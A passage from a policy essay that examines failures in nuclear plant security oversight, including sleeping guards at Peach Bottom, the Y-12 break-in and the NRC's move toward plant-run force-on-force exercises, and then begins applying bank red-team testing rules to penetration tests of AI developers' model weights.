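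Beal had told a field supervisor about the videos in June, and the field supervisor had passed the guards' names to a more senior one. Later that month, two supervisors told Beal to stop bringing video devices into the protected area. A plant has good reason to ban cameras, since footage of its defences could help an attacker, but the supervisors enforced the ban against Beal and failed to act on what he had told them.

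### The warning letter

The NRC could have discovered the sleeping months earlier. In late March 2007, its inspectors at Peach Bottom received a letter from a former Wackenhut security manager on behalf of guards who were afraid to come forward. He reported that exhausted guards napped for ten minutes or more, woke for radio checks and went back to sleep, and that colleagues woke those who might miss a call. He suggested hiding cameras in the guard towers and the "personnel staging areas", which included the ready room.

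The NRC's regional office decided that the letter raised no immediate safety issue and referred its main claims to Exelon. Two Exelon investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards. None of the nine belonged to the team in the videos, which was off duty at the time. The investigators concentrated on the guard towers because the NRC's referral mentioned the towers, and they never visited the ready room. The NRC had not passed on the letter's suggestion to watch the staging areas or its claim that guards woke each other for radio checks.

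Exelon reported in May that it could not substantiate the claims. An NRC inspector who reviewed the reply doubted that supervisors' visits would catch anyone and thought random radio checks were the only practical method. But the letter had explained how guards defeated radio checks. The NRC asked Exelon how often it made the checks, accepted the answer, and closed the case on August 22. Nineteen days later, a reporter from the New York television station WCBS called to say that he had a video.

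The Inspector General pointed out that the NRC treated the March letter and the September call very differently. The caller at first gave fewer details than the letter, yet the regional office met the same day and judged the matter potentially significant. Some difference was reasonable, because a claim that someone has a video is stronger evidence than an unsupported letter. But the letter described how guards were sleeping and where to look, and the NRC could have checked both without a video.

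The NRC also had reasons to doubt the writer. He had raised ten other concerns in 2005, and the agency had not substantiated any of those it examined. An engineer found three earlier allegations about the Peach Bottom guards, including one about guards sleeping in the towers, and asked how many times the agency should review the same unsubstantiated claims.

How much the earlier inquiries should have reassured the engineer depends on how likely they were to detect sleeping guards. Suppose he initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that guards were sleeping, and each inquiry had only a 10 percent chance of detecting it. Three inquiries that found nothing should have lowered his estimate only to about 24 percent. If an inquiry had a 90 percent chance of detecting it, a single one that found nothing would have lowered his estimate to about 4 percent. Inquiries that consisted largely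 of asking guards whether they or their friends had slept were probably closer to the 10 percent case.

Some NRC officials thought that a more thorough inquiry would not have changed the outcome, because guards still denied knowing about the sleeping when NRC inspectors questioned them after the video surfaced. The denials are a reasonable defence of the decision to stop interviewing, but they also suggest that interviews were a poor way to check the claims. The letter's author told the Inspector General that he could have named guards who would confirm the claims. The NRC never contacted him, because he had asked it not to.

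The agency also missed an easier chance to check the claims. On April 30, the day it referred them to Exelon, it began a week-long security inspection at Peach Bottom. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) reports that two of the three inspectors interviewed knew about the letter, but nobody had changed the inspection's scope to follow it up. The inspectors visited three guard towers and found nothing.

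Speaking to reporters about the sleeping guards, the NRC's chairman said, "The NRC missed it. The plant missed it" (Klein 2008, *Statement of NRC Chairman Dale E. Klein at Peach Bottom*). He maintained that the plant's overall security had been adequate throughout. The public can't check this, because the NRC withheld its analysis of how the sleeping affected the plant's defences.

### What it cost

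Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract at Peach Bottom and replaced the company with its own guard force on November 1, 2007. Exelon later replaced Wackenhut at all ten of its nuclear plants, even though a review had found no problems of concern at the others, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*.

In January 2009 the NRC proposed a fine of $65,000. Peter Stockton of POGO said this would not deter a company that had made $2.7 billion the previous year. He calculated that the maximum penalty, $130,000 per violation per day, could have reached $23 million if the NRC had counted every day from the warning letter to the video. Nobody has proved that there was a violation on every one of those days. One violation on each of the four filmed dates would have come to $520,000, eight times the actual fine. The loss of contracts at ten plants probably worried guard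 companies far more than the fine did.

Beal lost his access to the plant in September 2007, when Exelon cited breaches of procedure and doubts about his trustworthiness. The company did not hire him for its new guard force, saying he failed to meet a minimum selection criterion, according to a news report that Three Mile Island Alert reposted. His lawyers alleged retaliation in POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*. Whatever Exelon's motive, other guards could see that the man who exposed the sleeping guards had lost his job.

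### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12 to protest and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The break-in tested only whether the site could notice three people on foot and stop them in time, which is easier than defeating a trained assault team.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms and a failure to maintain critical security equipment. Guards had misunderstood security protocols and communicated badly. Officials later reported that they had repaired the site's cameras and increased patrols.

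Y-12 had also relied too much on compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes for something that isn't working. If a camera breaks, for example, a site might send a guard to look whenever the nearby alarm sounds. This is sensible for a night or two, but over months guards have to keep driving out to check what they could have seen on a screen, and the site needs enough guards to do it. Y-12 was also cutting back on guards. NNSA had told managers to plan for smaller security budgets, and the guard contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, had reduced patrols and announced plans to cut 70 jobs, as Security Magazine reported. Each saving may have looked acceptable to someone who assumed that the other protection was still in place.

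The Inspector General also criticised contract management. B&W ran Y-12, while WSI-Oak Ridge guarded it. When one company maintains equipment that another depends on, the first doesn't feel the full effects of a slow repair, and the second can get used to working around the fault. Only the government, which pays both, is then responsible for the whole system.

Before the break-in, Y-12's contractors had assessed their own security as good, and federal officials at the site had endorsed those assessments. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, officials from DOE's inspection office described the department's approach to contractors at its high-security sites as "eyes on, hands off". Federal endorsement adds little evidence if officials mostly read what contractors write about themselves. The Inspector General concluded that both the contractors' controls and federal oversight had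 missed early signs of trouble.

A force-on-force exercise might have revealed some of these faults, such as poor communication. It would have been a weak test of how operators treat alarms, because an exercise can't reproduce the boredom that makes people ignore them. Suppose animals and weather set off 200 false alarms a day, and a real intruder comes once in ten years. An operator would then see about 730,000 false alarms for every real one, and would learn to assume that each alarm is false. If a mock attack has to start within a known two-hour window, the same operator will see about 17 false alarms and one caused by the attack, and will check every alarm carefully.

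Buying equipment also doesn't guarantee a working security system. In a separate audit, which POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes, the Inspector General found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on physical security without developing the comprehensive method NNSA required for managing and integrating its security systems.

### Long weeks and short courses at Oak Ridge

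Seven years before the break-in, inspectors found problems with the readiness of guards at Y-12 and the neighbouring Department of Energy (DOE) sites at Oak Ridge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Training at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Reservation* (2005) began with an allegation that a guard had been credited with training he never received. The inspectors confirmed the essence of the allegation and found much else wrong.

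DOE's manual limited guards to 60 hours of work a week. In the 2004 fiscal year, 39 percent of the special response team at Y-12, the officers meant to defeat the most capable attackers, averaged more than that, as did 28 percent of the other guards. Over 40 percent of these guards worked more than 70 hours. In May 2002, DOE had allowed up to 72 hours a week because of the extra demands after September 11, on the understanding that the site would hire more guards. Almost three years later, guards were still working long weeks, and some exceeded the 72-hour limit.

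The guards also trained less than their records indicated. Special response officers in the inspectors' sample spent an average of 89 hours on combat training but received credit for 154. On one day, officers trained for four and a half hours but got credit for 12 courses that should have taken 24 hours in total. Guards also signed attendance sheets for on-the-job training they hadn't received because they had said, when asked, that they didn't need it. On four occasions someone had forged a signature, and the inspectors couldn't find out who.

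Wackenhut replied that it trained guards to a standard, not for a fixed number of hours, so guards who passed DOE's qualification tests had met the requirements. DOE's local managers supported the company, noting that about 98 percent of guards passed the annual fitness tests and that the union agreement permitted the long hours.

Wackenhut's argument has some merit, because a guard who shoots accurately after two hours of practice doesn't become more effective by completing six. The inspectors did not measure how well the guards fought, so the missing hours don't prove that they fought badly. However, another DOE office had found weak tactical skills among some Oak Ridge guards in 2004, and many of the shortened courses taught tactics. Guards at a comparable site completed nearly all their planned hours, so the plan was feasible.

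The argument also depends on the tests accurately measuring what guards can do, which was doubtful at a site where guards had seen the attack plans before a test in 2003. Nor does it excuse Wackenhut's reporting. If the company considered 89 hours enough, it could have reported that figure and defended the decision. Instead, it reported the planned hours to DOE and stated in the self-evaluation used to set its fee that it had met all the year's training objectives at Y-12.

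The fitness programme had a similar weakness. DOE paid guards to exercise in their own time on an honour system, so the payments were no evidence that anyone had exercised. All ten guards the inspectors questioned admitted that they didn't always do it, mostly because they were working so much overtime. An internal analysis found that the force's aerobic capacity had fallen by a modest 3.3 percent between 2000 and 2003, and most guards still passed their fitness tests.

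### Missing weapons at Turkey Point

An exercise can also hide a fault by replacing whatever is faulty. In January 2008 the NRC proposed a $208,000 fine against Florida Power and Light, which ran the Turkey Point nuclear plant, according to the NRC's *Current Issues and Actions*. In about April 2004 and August 2005, the company had failed to ensure that every armed responder had a contingency weapon, a weapon for use in an attack. It had also given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information and failed to report the problem within the required hour.

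Guards in a mock battle carry exercise weapons instead of their own, so a guard who has no usable rifle at his post on an ordinary day could still be fully armed during the exercise. However realistic the attack plan is, the exercise would not reveal this problem. Someone has to inspect the weapons locker at the post to find it.

In April 2008 the NRC proposed another fine against the company, this one for $130,000, because Wackenhut guards at Turkey Point had slept on duty. An NRC investigation had found "wilfully inattentive" guards there in 2006, so Peach Bottom was not the first plant with this problem. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, a security sergeant falsified an inventory of security equipment, so an inspector who read only the inventory would have seen nothing wrong.

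### Who found the failures

| Failure | How it came to light | What had failed to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping guards at Peach Bottom | A guard's videos, shown to a television station | An NRC exercise the year before, an NRC inspection and the owner's inquiry |
| Poor alarm response and maintenance at Y-12 | Three intruders, then an inquiry | Self-assessments that federal officials endorsed |
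| Missing training at Oak Ridge | An allegation, then a comparison of training, payroll and site access records | The contractor's reports to DOE |
| Inattentive guards at Indian Point and Beaver Valley, 2007 | NRC inspectors on routine tours | No earlier check on record |

Exercises revealed none of these failures, though they have revealed many faults in how guards fight. Tiredness, neglected repairs and false records mostly affect the days when nobody is watching, and the guards themselves know most about those days.

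Guards can also be mistaken or have a grudge. According to Klein, the NRC receives 500 to 600 allegations a year, and only about one in ten is serious enough to lead to enforcement, though that is still 50 or 60 a year. Most allegations don't justify a large investigation, so it makes sense to start with a quick check that could confirm the claim, such as an unannounced visit to the place it names.

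### Checking an ordinary night

After Peach Bottom, NRC inspectors began making random, unannounced visits to guard posts at all nuclear plants, including at night and on weekends, according to an NRC letter (2007). Frequent visits can catch even short naps. If a guard sleeps for half an hour of each 12-hour shift, two randomly timed visits per shift have about an 8 percent chance of catching him on a given shift and about a 92 percent chance of catching him at least once in 30 shifts.

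Exelon already required supervisors to visit every fixed post at least twice a shift. But supervisors couldn't enter the towers without alerting the guards, so even 60 visits wouldn't catch a guard who woke at the knock. Improving the lock, the window or the route to the post may therefore do more good than doubling the number of visits. The checks also need to start before a scandal. Inspectors made extra night-time visits to Peach Bottom after the television station's call and found nobody asleep, as one would expect when the whole guard force had just received a warning about sleeping on duty.

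The former manager's more covert suggestions included watching the towers from a hillside and placing NRC staff undercover in the guard force. The NRC's review team objected that inspectors sneaking around a plant could startle armed guards. This is a serious objection to some of his methods, but it doesn't apply to a camera in the ready room. The reviewers noted that plants might install such cameras and suggested that the NRC consider using the recordings.

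Maintenance records can show whether an exercise tested the site in its normal condition. An assessor should ask how long each camera and sensor was out of service over the past year, what replaced it, and whether the replacement was in place. If a guard post was meant to replace a broken camera, the guards' rosters should show that it was staffed. The assessor can then apply the idea of DOE's staffing snapshot to equipment. If three cameras were broken on a random night the month before, they stay switched off in the exercise unless the site can show that it has since repaired them permanently. Otherwise the site can make hurried repairs for the exercise week, which comes once every three years, and be tested in better condition than usual.

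The Oak Ridge inspectors showed how to check records that people have a reason to falsify. They compared training transcripts with payroll charges and site entry logs. A guard can sign for a course in a few seconds, but it's much harder to fake a day at the training centre in the entry log. Inspectors could check patrols the same way, by comparing the patrol sheet with card-reader records from the doors along the route.

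A reporting hotline is not enough unless guards feel safe using it and supervisors act on what they hear. Wackenhut's Safe-2-Say programme sometimes worked. In April 2007, an investigation that began with reports to the programme found that guards on another Peach Bottom team had lied to cover up misconduct. But guards told NRC inspectors that they had kept quiet about the sleeping because they feared the consequences, and supervisors who did hear about it failed to act.

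Under the NRC's own rules, staff were not supposed to refer allegations against a plant's management back to that plant. Two of the three claims in the March letter were against Exelon's managers, who were accused of knowing about the sleeping and making guards afraid to report it. The regional office referred them anyway, because a plant has access to its own staff and records and the NRC has few inspectors. The resident inspectors already at Peach Bottom could have checked for sleeping guards without a full NRC investigation. Beal would not have needed to carry a camera into the plant to be believed if they had asked the guards' representative when people usually slept, obtained a key to the ready room and gone in without knocking.

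## Who should run the exercise: the regulator or the plant

When the NRC asked Exelon to investigate its own guards at Peach Bottom in 2007, Exelon found nothing wrong. After 2028, the agency plans to rely on plants in a similar way, by having each one run its own force-on-force exercises while the NRC watches. The nuclear industry asked for much the same thing in the late 1990s and was close to getting it when the September 11 attacks happened.

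### The cancellation of 1998

In the summer of 1998, NRC managers ended the agency's mock attacks, then called Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC spokesmen cited the budget. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames the industry, which had lost at nearly half the plants tested and pressed the agency to stop.

David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent that August, and three security specialists from one of the NRC's regional offices filed another. They argued that the rules, as the agency applied them, didn't ensure that a plant could defeat the design basis threat. Ordinary inspections checked whether a plant followed its NRC-approved security plan, but only the mock attacks checked whether the plan worked. Plants fixed the weaknesses voluntarily, and one of the dissenters said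 that some dropped the extra protection once the test was over.

The panel that reviewed the dissents largely agreed with them about the problem. According to the NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*, most plants complied with their plans but couldn't necessarily show that they could defeat the attackers they were supposed to. The panel nevertheless recommended stopping the tests until the agency had reconciled its rules. It worried about backfitting, or imposing new requirements on a plant that already has its licence. The NRC has to justify a backfit, and a test that pushed plants into buying more protection might impose one without that justification. This legal concern was legitimate, but these were the only tests that revealed the gap between complying with a plan and being able to defeat an attack.

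The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) made the cancellation public on November 3. The next day the NRC (1998) said such reports were misleading because its other inspections continued, but it didn't answer the dissenters' point that those inspections checked something else. On November 10 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, reinstated the programme, starting with the 11 plants it had not yet tested. She also ordered a review of the rules, so the agency could work on the legal problem without giving up the tests.

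### What Orrik would accept

An NRC task force then proposed that plants run small drills every three months and a full exercise every two years. NRC inspectors would watch the exercises, and a new rule would require plants to fix the weaknesses they found. Orrik had called an earlier version of self-testing "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" in a second dissent, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. But at a public meeting in May 1999, recorded in the NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999), he called the task force's proposals "reasonable and responsible" and said he supported them.

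His support was conditional on the NRC's presence. He told the commissioners that plants were businesses under pressure to cut costs, and that the NRC had to be there to counter that pressure until the commissioners decided that the industry could do the job alone. He didn't think that time had come. So it would be wrong to cite Orrik as an opponent of every exercise run by a plant, or his support in 1999 as approval of any particular scheme.

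At the same meeting, Orrik and Richard Rosano, who headed the NRC's reactor safeguards section, disagreed about what counted as losing an exercise. Orrik counted a serious weakness whenever the mock attackers realistically reached a target set and pretended to destroy it. This had happened about 40 times at 27 plants, or 47 percent of those tested. Rosano put the share of plants with significant vulnerabilities at 6 or 7 percent. He argued that Orrik's figure left out backup safety systems and what reactor operators could do to prevent a release of radiation. Orrik replied that his instructions had not allowed him to consider the operators, and that they would probably have prevented a release in some cases but not in others.

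Both men were looking at the same exercises, but their definitions of failure gave rates that differed about sevenfold. A plant or regulator that controls the definition therefore also controls much of the result.

The industry's main complaint was "creep". John McGaha, an executive at Entergy, said his company had added guards because of the tests, although no rule required it. Orrik, who had attended 56 of the 58 tests, said the criteria had never changed. Samuel Collins, a senior NRC official, thought plants were copying one another's defences and hiring consultants to help them pass. That would explain why costs rose even if the standard stayed the same. Some of this spending was surely worthwhile because it fixed real weaknesses, but plants could reasonably object to a requirement that nobody had written down.

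By 2001 the NRC was moving towards the industry's position. In January the commissioners told their staff, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2001), not to issue violations under the general security requirement over what happened in an exercise. Plants would correct the problems through their own programmes. In July the NRC (2001) announced a one-year pilot in which eight volunteer plants would test themselves, as a possible replacement for its own mock attacks. The pilot's one large advantage was that plants would hold a full exercise every three years, while the NRC was managing one about every eight.

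Around the start of 2002, Orrik told the journalist Shelley Smithson, writing for the magazine Grist, that he had "severe misgivings" about whether the NRC could judge a test that the plant had planned and carried out. He thought nothing could stop plants from teaching to the test. Doug Walters of NEI, the industry's lobby, replied that the NRC should oversee "how well we assess ourselves".

Evidence from that period suggests that plants did not assess themselves well. A government audit quoted in Public Citizen's *Government Auditor's Report Highlights NRC's Failure to Effectively Regulate Nuclear Plant Security* found that none of the self-assessments at 104 plants (evidently counting each reactor as a plant) identified a security problem from 2001 to the middle of 2003. There were very likely problems to find. These were self-assessments in general, though, and a plant would find it harder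 to overlook losing a mock battle while inspectors watched.

### From three exercises to none

The NRC's share of the testing has shrunk since the 2005 law, which seemed to settle the question in the agency's favour. The number of NRC exercises per inspection had already fallen from three to two by October 2018, when the commissioners asked for a plan to cut it to one and to more closely observe an exercise run by the plant. The staff sent them the plan in May 2019. The commissioners approved it five years later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

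By then the industry wanted a larger role in the exercises. In March 2025, NEI proposed that plants write the scenarios for exercises that the NRC would still lead. In May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulates. At the end of July, NEI asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at power plants. It repeated the request in September. If the NRC refused, NEI said, it would support a system in which the agency set the main features of each scenario, the plant wrote the details, and the agency approved the result.

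The NRC's staff proposed something close to NEI's second choice. Their *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), also known as SECY-26-0015, proposed returning to two NRC exercises in each three-year cycle and dropping the observed one. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated April 2, the commissioners accepted most of the paper but not the proposed number of exercises. They also ordered a later change that the staff had not recommended.

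| | Staff proposal, February 2026 | Commission's decision for 2026 to 2028 | Commission's decision for later cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises the NRC conducts | Two | One | None |
| Plant-run exercises the NRC observes | None | One | One |
| Who writes the scenario | The plant if it wishes, with NRC approval; otherwise the NRC | As the staff proposed, for the NRC's exercise | The plant runs the exercise; the staff must describe the new system by June 2028 |
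| What follows a loss | No rating, and no finding for the loss alone | As the staff proposed | Not specified |
| Attackers and laser gear | An industry-managed team; gear from the NRC | The same, for the NRC's exercise | A move away from those the NRC provides |

If a plant chooses to write the scenario, the NRC still picks the target sets, the directions of attack and the features of the design basis threat to include. The plant turns these into a detailed attack plan and instructions for the controllers. NRC staff expected most plants, if not all, to choose this option. An inspector who sees a guard break a rule during an exercise can still record a finding for the violation, but not for the guards' defeat.

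The staff also told the commissioners about two changes that didn't need a vote. One was a cap on how difficult a scenario can be. The other would end live testing of some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through "unattended openings", which are narrow passages that cross a security boundary.

Accounts of the decision differ a little. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that the agency would phase out its own drills by 2028, but under the memo the agency keeps leading one per plant until the current cycle ends. The NRC's one-page public explanation, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), dates the vote to April 3 and describes the plants' larger part in writing scenarios, but doesn't mention that the agency will later stop conducting exercises. The memo doesn't show how each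 of the five commissioners voted, which the agency records separately.

The NRC then issued a new force-on-force procedure on June 5, and it took effect on July 1, according to the agency's *Baseline Security Inspection Program Revisions* (2026).

### The case for the plants

Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that plants "know their facilities better than we do" and that their help would make scenarios more realistic. Plants do know many details better. An engineer who has worked at a plant for twenty years knows which door sticks and how long it takes to cut through a particular grille, while an inspector who visits for a week may guess wrong.

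The same engineer also knows which attack the plant would least like to face. Knowledge of the site improves a test only if the people who have it want to find the weak spot. In the current cycle, the NRC chooses the target and the direction of attack, which reduces this problem if its inspectors know the plant well enough to choose badly defended ones. Groom said the agency would never release all control, but the commissioners' memo doesn't say whether the NRC will still choose the target once plants run the exercises.

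The staff made a good argument about artificialities, the features of an exercise that a real attack would lack, such as simulations and time-outs. These can decide who wins. In the six years of ratings in the earlier table, nine exercises had no clear outcome and the guards clearly lost six. A formal finding against a plant that lost because an explosion was badly simulated would be unfair, and the plant would have good reason to contest it.

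Ratings also affect how people behave before the exercise. According to the staff, the words "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenario planning. A plant that expects a bad rating if it loses will fight to remove the most dangerous attack from the plan, when it might otherwise let the attack go ahead and learn from it.

The staff pointed to two areas where the NRC already works this way. Plants write the scenarios for their own emergency drills, in which workers practise responding to an accident, and are expected to find their own mistakes. They can also take a larger part in preparing the exams for reactor operators. The comparison with emergency drills is useful but limited, because nobody in a drill plays an intelligent opponent, so an easy scenario is less likely to hide the one weakness that matters.

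The Department of Energy (DOE) is a closer precedent because analysts at its sites already write the scenarios. But its independent assessors still choose among them and bring their own attackers. DOE's practice therefore supports the staff's proposal much better than the commissioners' plan for later cycles. The staff noted that DOE's process is not a precise fit, since DOE tests government facilities.

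Savings are a weaker argument than they first appear. NRC staff estimated that their changes to security inspections as a whole would cut the annual effort at each plant from 287 hours to between 149 and 170. Much of the reduction comes from simpler planning. If a plant writes the scenarios, one team leader and one inspector spend two days approving them, or 32 hours in total, compared with 96 hours if the NRC writes them.

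Other parts of the change save almost nothing. Dropping the finding for a lost exercise saves about two hours of paperwork each time. Guards lost eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, so the NRC would have saved about 16 hours over that period. A second NRC exercise takes only 32 inspector-hours per plant every three years, because the attackers, lasers and inspectors are already there, though plants also have to pay for the guards who take part. The NRC staff had good reason to call two exercises the best number, because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack. If a fault shows up in half of all attacks, cutting two exercises to one lowers the chance of seeing it from 75 to 50 percent. The observed exercise makes up for some of that loss if it is equally demanding.

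### The case against

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he called them "stage-managed" and said the conflict of interest would violate the NRC's mandate from Congress.

The comparison is exaggerated, since professional wrestlers agree on the winner and nobody has shown that plants would. But a plant can make its exercise easier without arranging the result, by choosing attackers who have never beaten its guards or having them breach the thickest door. Each choice might look reasonable to an inspector who arrives for the day. The commissioners have also asked the staff to find cheaper ways to observe, such as sending fewer inspectors and using more technology. Inspectors watching by camera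 may notice that the attackers took too long at a fence, but they won't learn from the footage that the planners rejected a faster route a month earlier.

Lyman's history makes the old system look more independent than it was. He writes that the NRC provided the attackers in the 1990s, but the agency's Inspector General found that the industry was responsible for staffing them. The NRC's exercises have never been fully independent of the plants, but three protections set them apart from the exercises that plants run: NRC control of the scenario, separate attackers, and the NRC's own laser gear. The NRC has already loosened its control of the scenario, and under the plan for later cycles it would also give up the other two protections.

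The staff's paper lists drawbacks, most of which critics could cite. The quality of scenarios might vary from plant to plant, and disputes over them would need a new appeals process. Inspectors might miss violations in areas the agency considers less risky, might not visit some areas at regular intervals, and might take longer to find weaknesses in cybersecurity.

The staff describe the remaining drawbacks as matters of perception. They say people might see the NRC's oversight as less direct, plants as less accountable for fixing their faults, and exercises as no longer covering the full design basis threat. But if a plant writes the scenario, the oversight is in fact less direct. The staff may be right that approval by inspectors is enough, but the "clear communication" they recommend wouldn't make it enough.

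The cap on difficulty deserves the same scrutiny. DOE has a similar scheme, which scores each scenario by the abilities it gives the attackers. In a hypothetical example, an attack from two directions might score three points, a vehicle bomb three, and help from an insider two, with a limit of six. The attackers could then combine any two of these but not all three. The limit would stop planners from giving attackers an unrealistic set of advantages, and would make results from different plants easier to compare. But no exercise would test whether the guards could handle all three together, even if the official threat included that combination. With one exercise every three years, testing each pair once would take nine years.

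Orrik told the commissioners in 1999 that his team had never used the whole design basis threat, so a cap would not be entirely new. A regulator should worry more that the industry was developing the scoring method, which the NRC's staff would then evaluate. In 2006 GAO criticised a similar arrangement. The NRC had changed parts of the design basis threat after the industry objected to certain weapons, and GAO found that this made the threat appear to be based on what the industry thought reasonable to defend against. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence.

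Ending live tests of unattended openings is easier to defend. Someone can measure a drain and time a person crawling through it without staging a mock attack, and the result will probably be more accurate. The staff said other inspections would cover such routes. The change does harm only if those inspections miss something, but the staff estimate that time spent on security inspections other than force-on-force will fall by about a third. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), links the wider changes to a shift in the agency's resources "from oversight to licensing".

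### Does the law allow it?

Under Section 170D, the Commission "shall conduct" the security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the plan for later cycles legally dubious and points out that NRC staff never offered it as an option.

The law requires the Commission to conduct the *evaluation* but doesn't expressly say who must conduct the exercise within it, which leaves the agency some room. An inspector who watches and judges a plant's exercise is arguably evaluating the plant. But the history supports the critics. Congress passed the law after the NRC had come close to letting plants test themselves, and it would be odd if the law permitted what its supporters wanted to prevent.

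The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest may be harder to satisfy. The NRC has discretion over what is necessary, but it would have to explain why measures it relied on for two decades are no longer needed, or what will replace them. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's paper, but that paper proposed two exercises that the NRC would conduct itself, so their view is little evidence that the later plan is lawful.

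The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from June that would revise many security requirements, might also change what counts as a defeat. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a meltdown caused by attackers, even one as bad as Three Mile Island in 1979, would not count as radiological sabotage if the public's radiation dose stayed within set limits. Rosano made a similar argument in 1999, that reaching the target doesn't always lead to a harmful release. He had a point, but a plant that can satisfy the rule by limiting the release has less reason to stop attackers from reaching the reactor's equipment.

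### What would settle the argument by 2030

If the NRC's staff are right that ratings made plants defensive, plants should now report more of their own weaknesses. If the critics are right, plants will report fewer and run easier exercises than the NRC does.

We won't learn much from counting defeats at first, even if somebody keeps recording whether the attackers destroyed the target set. At the recent rate of about 18 inspections a year, the NRC will have observed some 55 plant-run exercises by the end of 2028. If guards lose 3.3 percent of exercises on average, as in the earlier table, they would have a 16 percent chance of winning all 55. By the end of 2030, after about 90 exercises, the chance of a perfect record would fall to 5 percent. A perfect record would then be suspicious, but it could also mean that plants had become more secure.

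A better measure is the share of the weaknesses seen by outsiders that the plant also finds itself. After each exercise, and before reading the plant's own critique, the inspectors could list every weakness they saw. If they list ten and the critique includes eight of them, the plant is probably examining itself honestly, but if it includes only two, the new emphasis on learning isn't working. The NRC could start doing this now and publish the totals without revealing where any plant is vulnerable.

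In the current cycle, every plant will also face one exercise run by the NRC and one it runs itself, so the results can be compared. If attackers get much further in the NRC's exercises, the critics will have strong evidence. But most plants will probably write the scenario for both, so the comparison can't show whether plants write easier scenarios than inspectors do. To test that, the NRC would have to keep writing the scenarios at some randomly chosen plants. It couldn't just use the plants that decline to write their own, because those may be the most confident in their defenses.

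The commissioners have told the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if it sees "significant declines or adverse trends" in performance. That is sensible, but the same memo ended the ratings, and the yearly report to Congress will no longer include the number of exercises guards won or lost. The commissioners also asked for a plan to make the transition by June 2028, but not for a decision on whether the evidence supports it.

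The most convincing evidence would come from attacking some plants again after they have run their own exercises. In 2029 and 2030 the NRC could pick 12 plants at random and test them using attackers from outside the industry and scenarios written by NRC inspectors. If a fifth of all plants had a serious weakness that their own exercises had missed but the NRC's would reveal, the agency would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one such plant among the 12. By the staff's estimates, the 12 inspections would take about 2,500 inspector-hours, less than a fifth of what the agency expects to save on security inspections over the same two years.

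## How a penetration test of an AI developer is run

An AI developer that wants a penetration test has to arrange it itself, so it makes most of the choices that the NRC has made for power plants. European banks are in between, because a bank hires and pays its own attackers but a financial supervisor has to approve its main choices. The staff who defend the bank's computers don't know that a test is under way. The bank rules are the most developed public model for this kind of test, and an AI developer could follow nearly all their steps.

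The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on the computer security of financial firms, requires significant banks to hold a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). This test is a red-team exercise. The European Central Bank (ECB) is the testing authority for these banks and has adopted the TIBER-EU framework for their tests, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. The euro area's central banks had already revised the framework to match the law, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the binding details.

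### Four things a company might call a security test

| | Who looks, and for how long | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | An auditor, checking records and samples against a standard | The required controls exist and staff mostly follow them | Whether the controls would stop anyone |
| Scoped penetration test | A few testers, for days or weeks, on a named system | These testers found no serious way into that system | The rest of the company, and whether anyone would notice an attack |
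| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the terms, for as long as the offer stands | People who looked reported few serious flaws | How many skilled people looked, and how hard |
| Red-team campaign | A team imitating a particular attacker, for months | This team couldn't reach the target, or the defenders caught it in time | Other attackers and other routes |

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. If no reports come in for a long time, the flaws may be hard to find or the reward may be too small. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that an unpublished software flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000. A developer that offers $5,000 for such a flaw will probably get reports only from people who would not have sold it elsewhere.

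The European Commission makes the same distinction between a scoped test and a campaign, so banks have to check that their testers have experience with red-team work as well as ordinary penetration tests.

As at nuclear sites, cheaper methods such as audits should come before a mock attack. Otherwise, a company might pay a team for three months to find a password that an audit could have found in a day.

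### Choosing the target and the attacker

A penetration test of a bank starts with the functions the bank can't operate without, such as payments. The testers then get "flags", specific things they must try to reach. At an AI developer the obvious flag is the weights of its newest model, but the company still has to decide what counts as reaching them. If the testers open the file, they show that the inner barriers failed, but not that a thief could get the file past the limits on outgoing data, which may be the last defence. To test those limits more safely than with the real weights, the testers can try to remove a decoy of the same size that is stored and monitored in exactly the same way.

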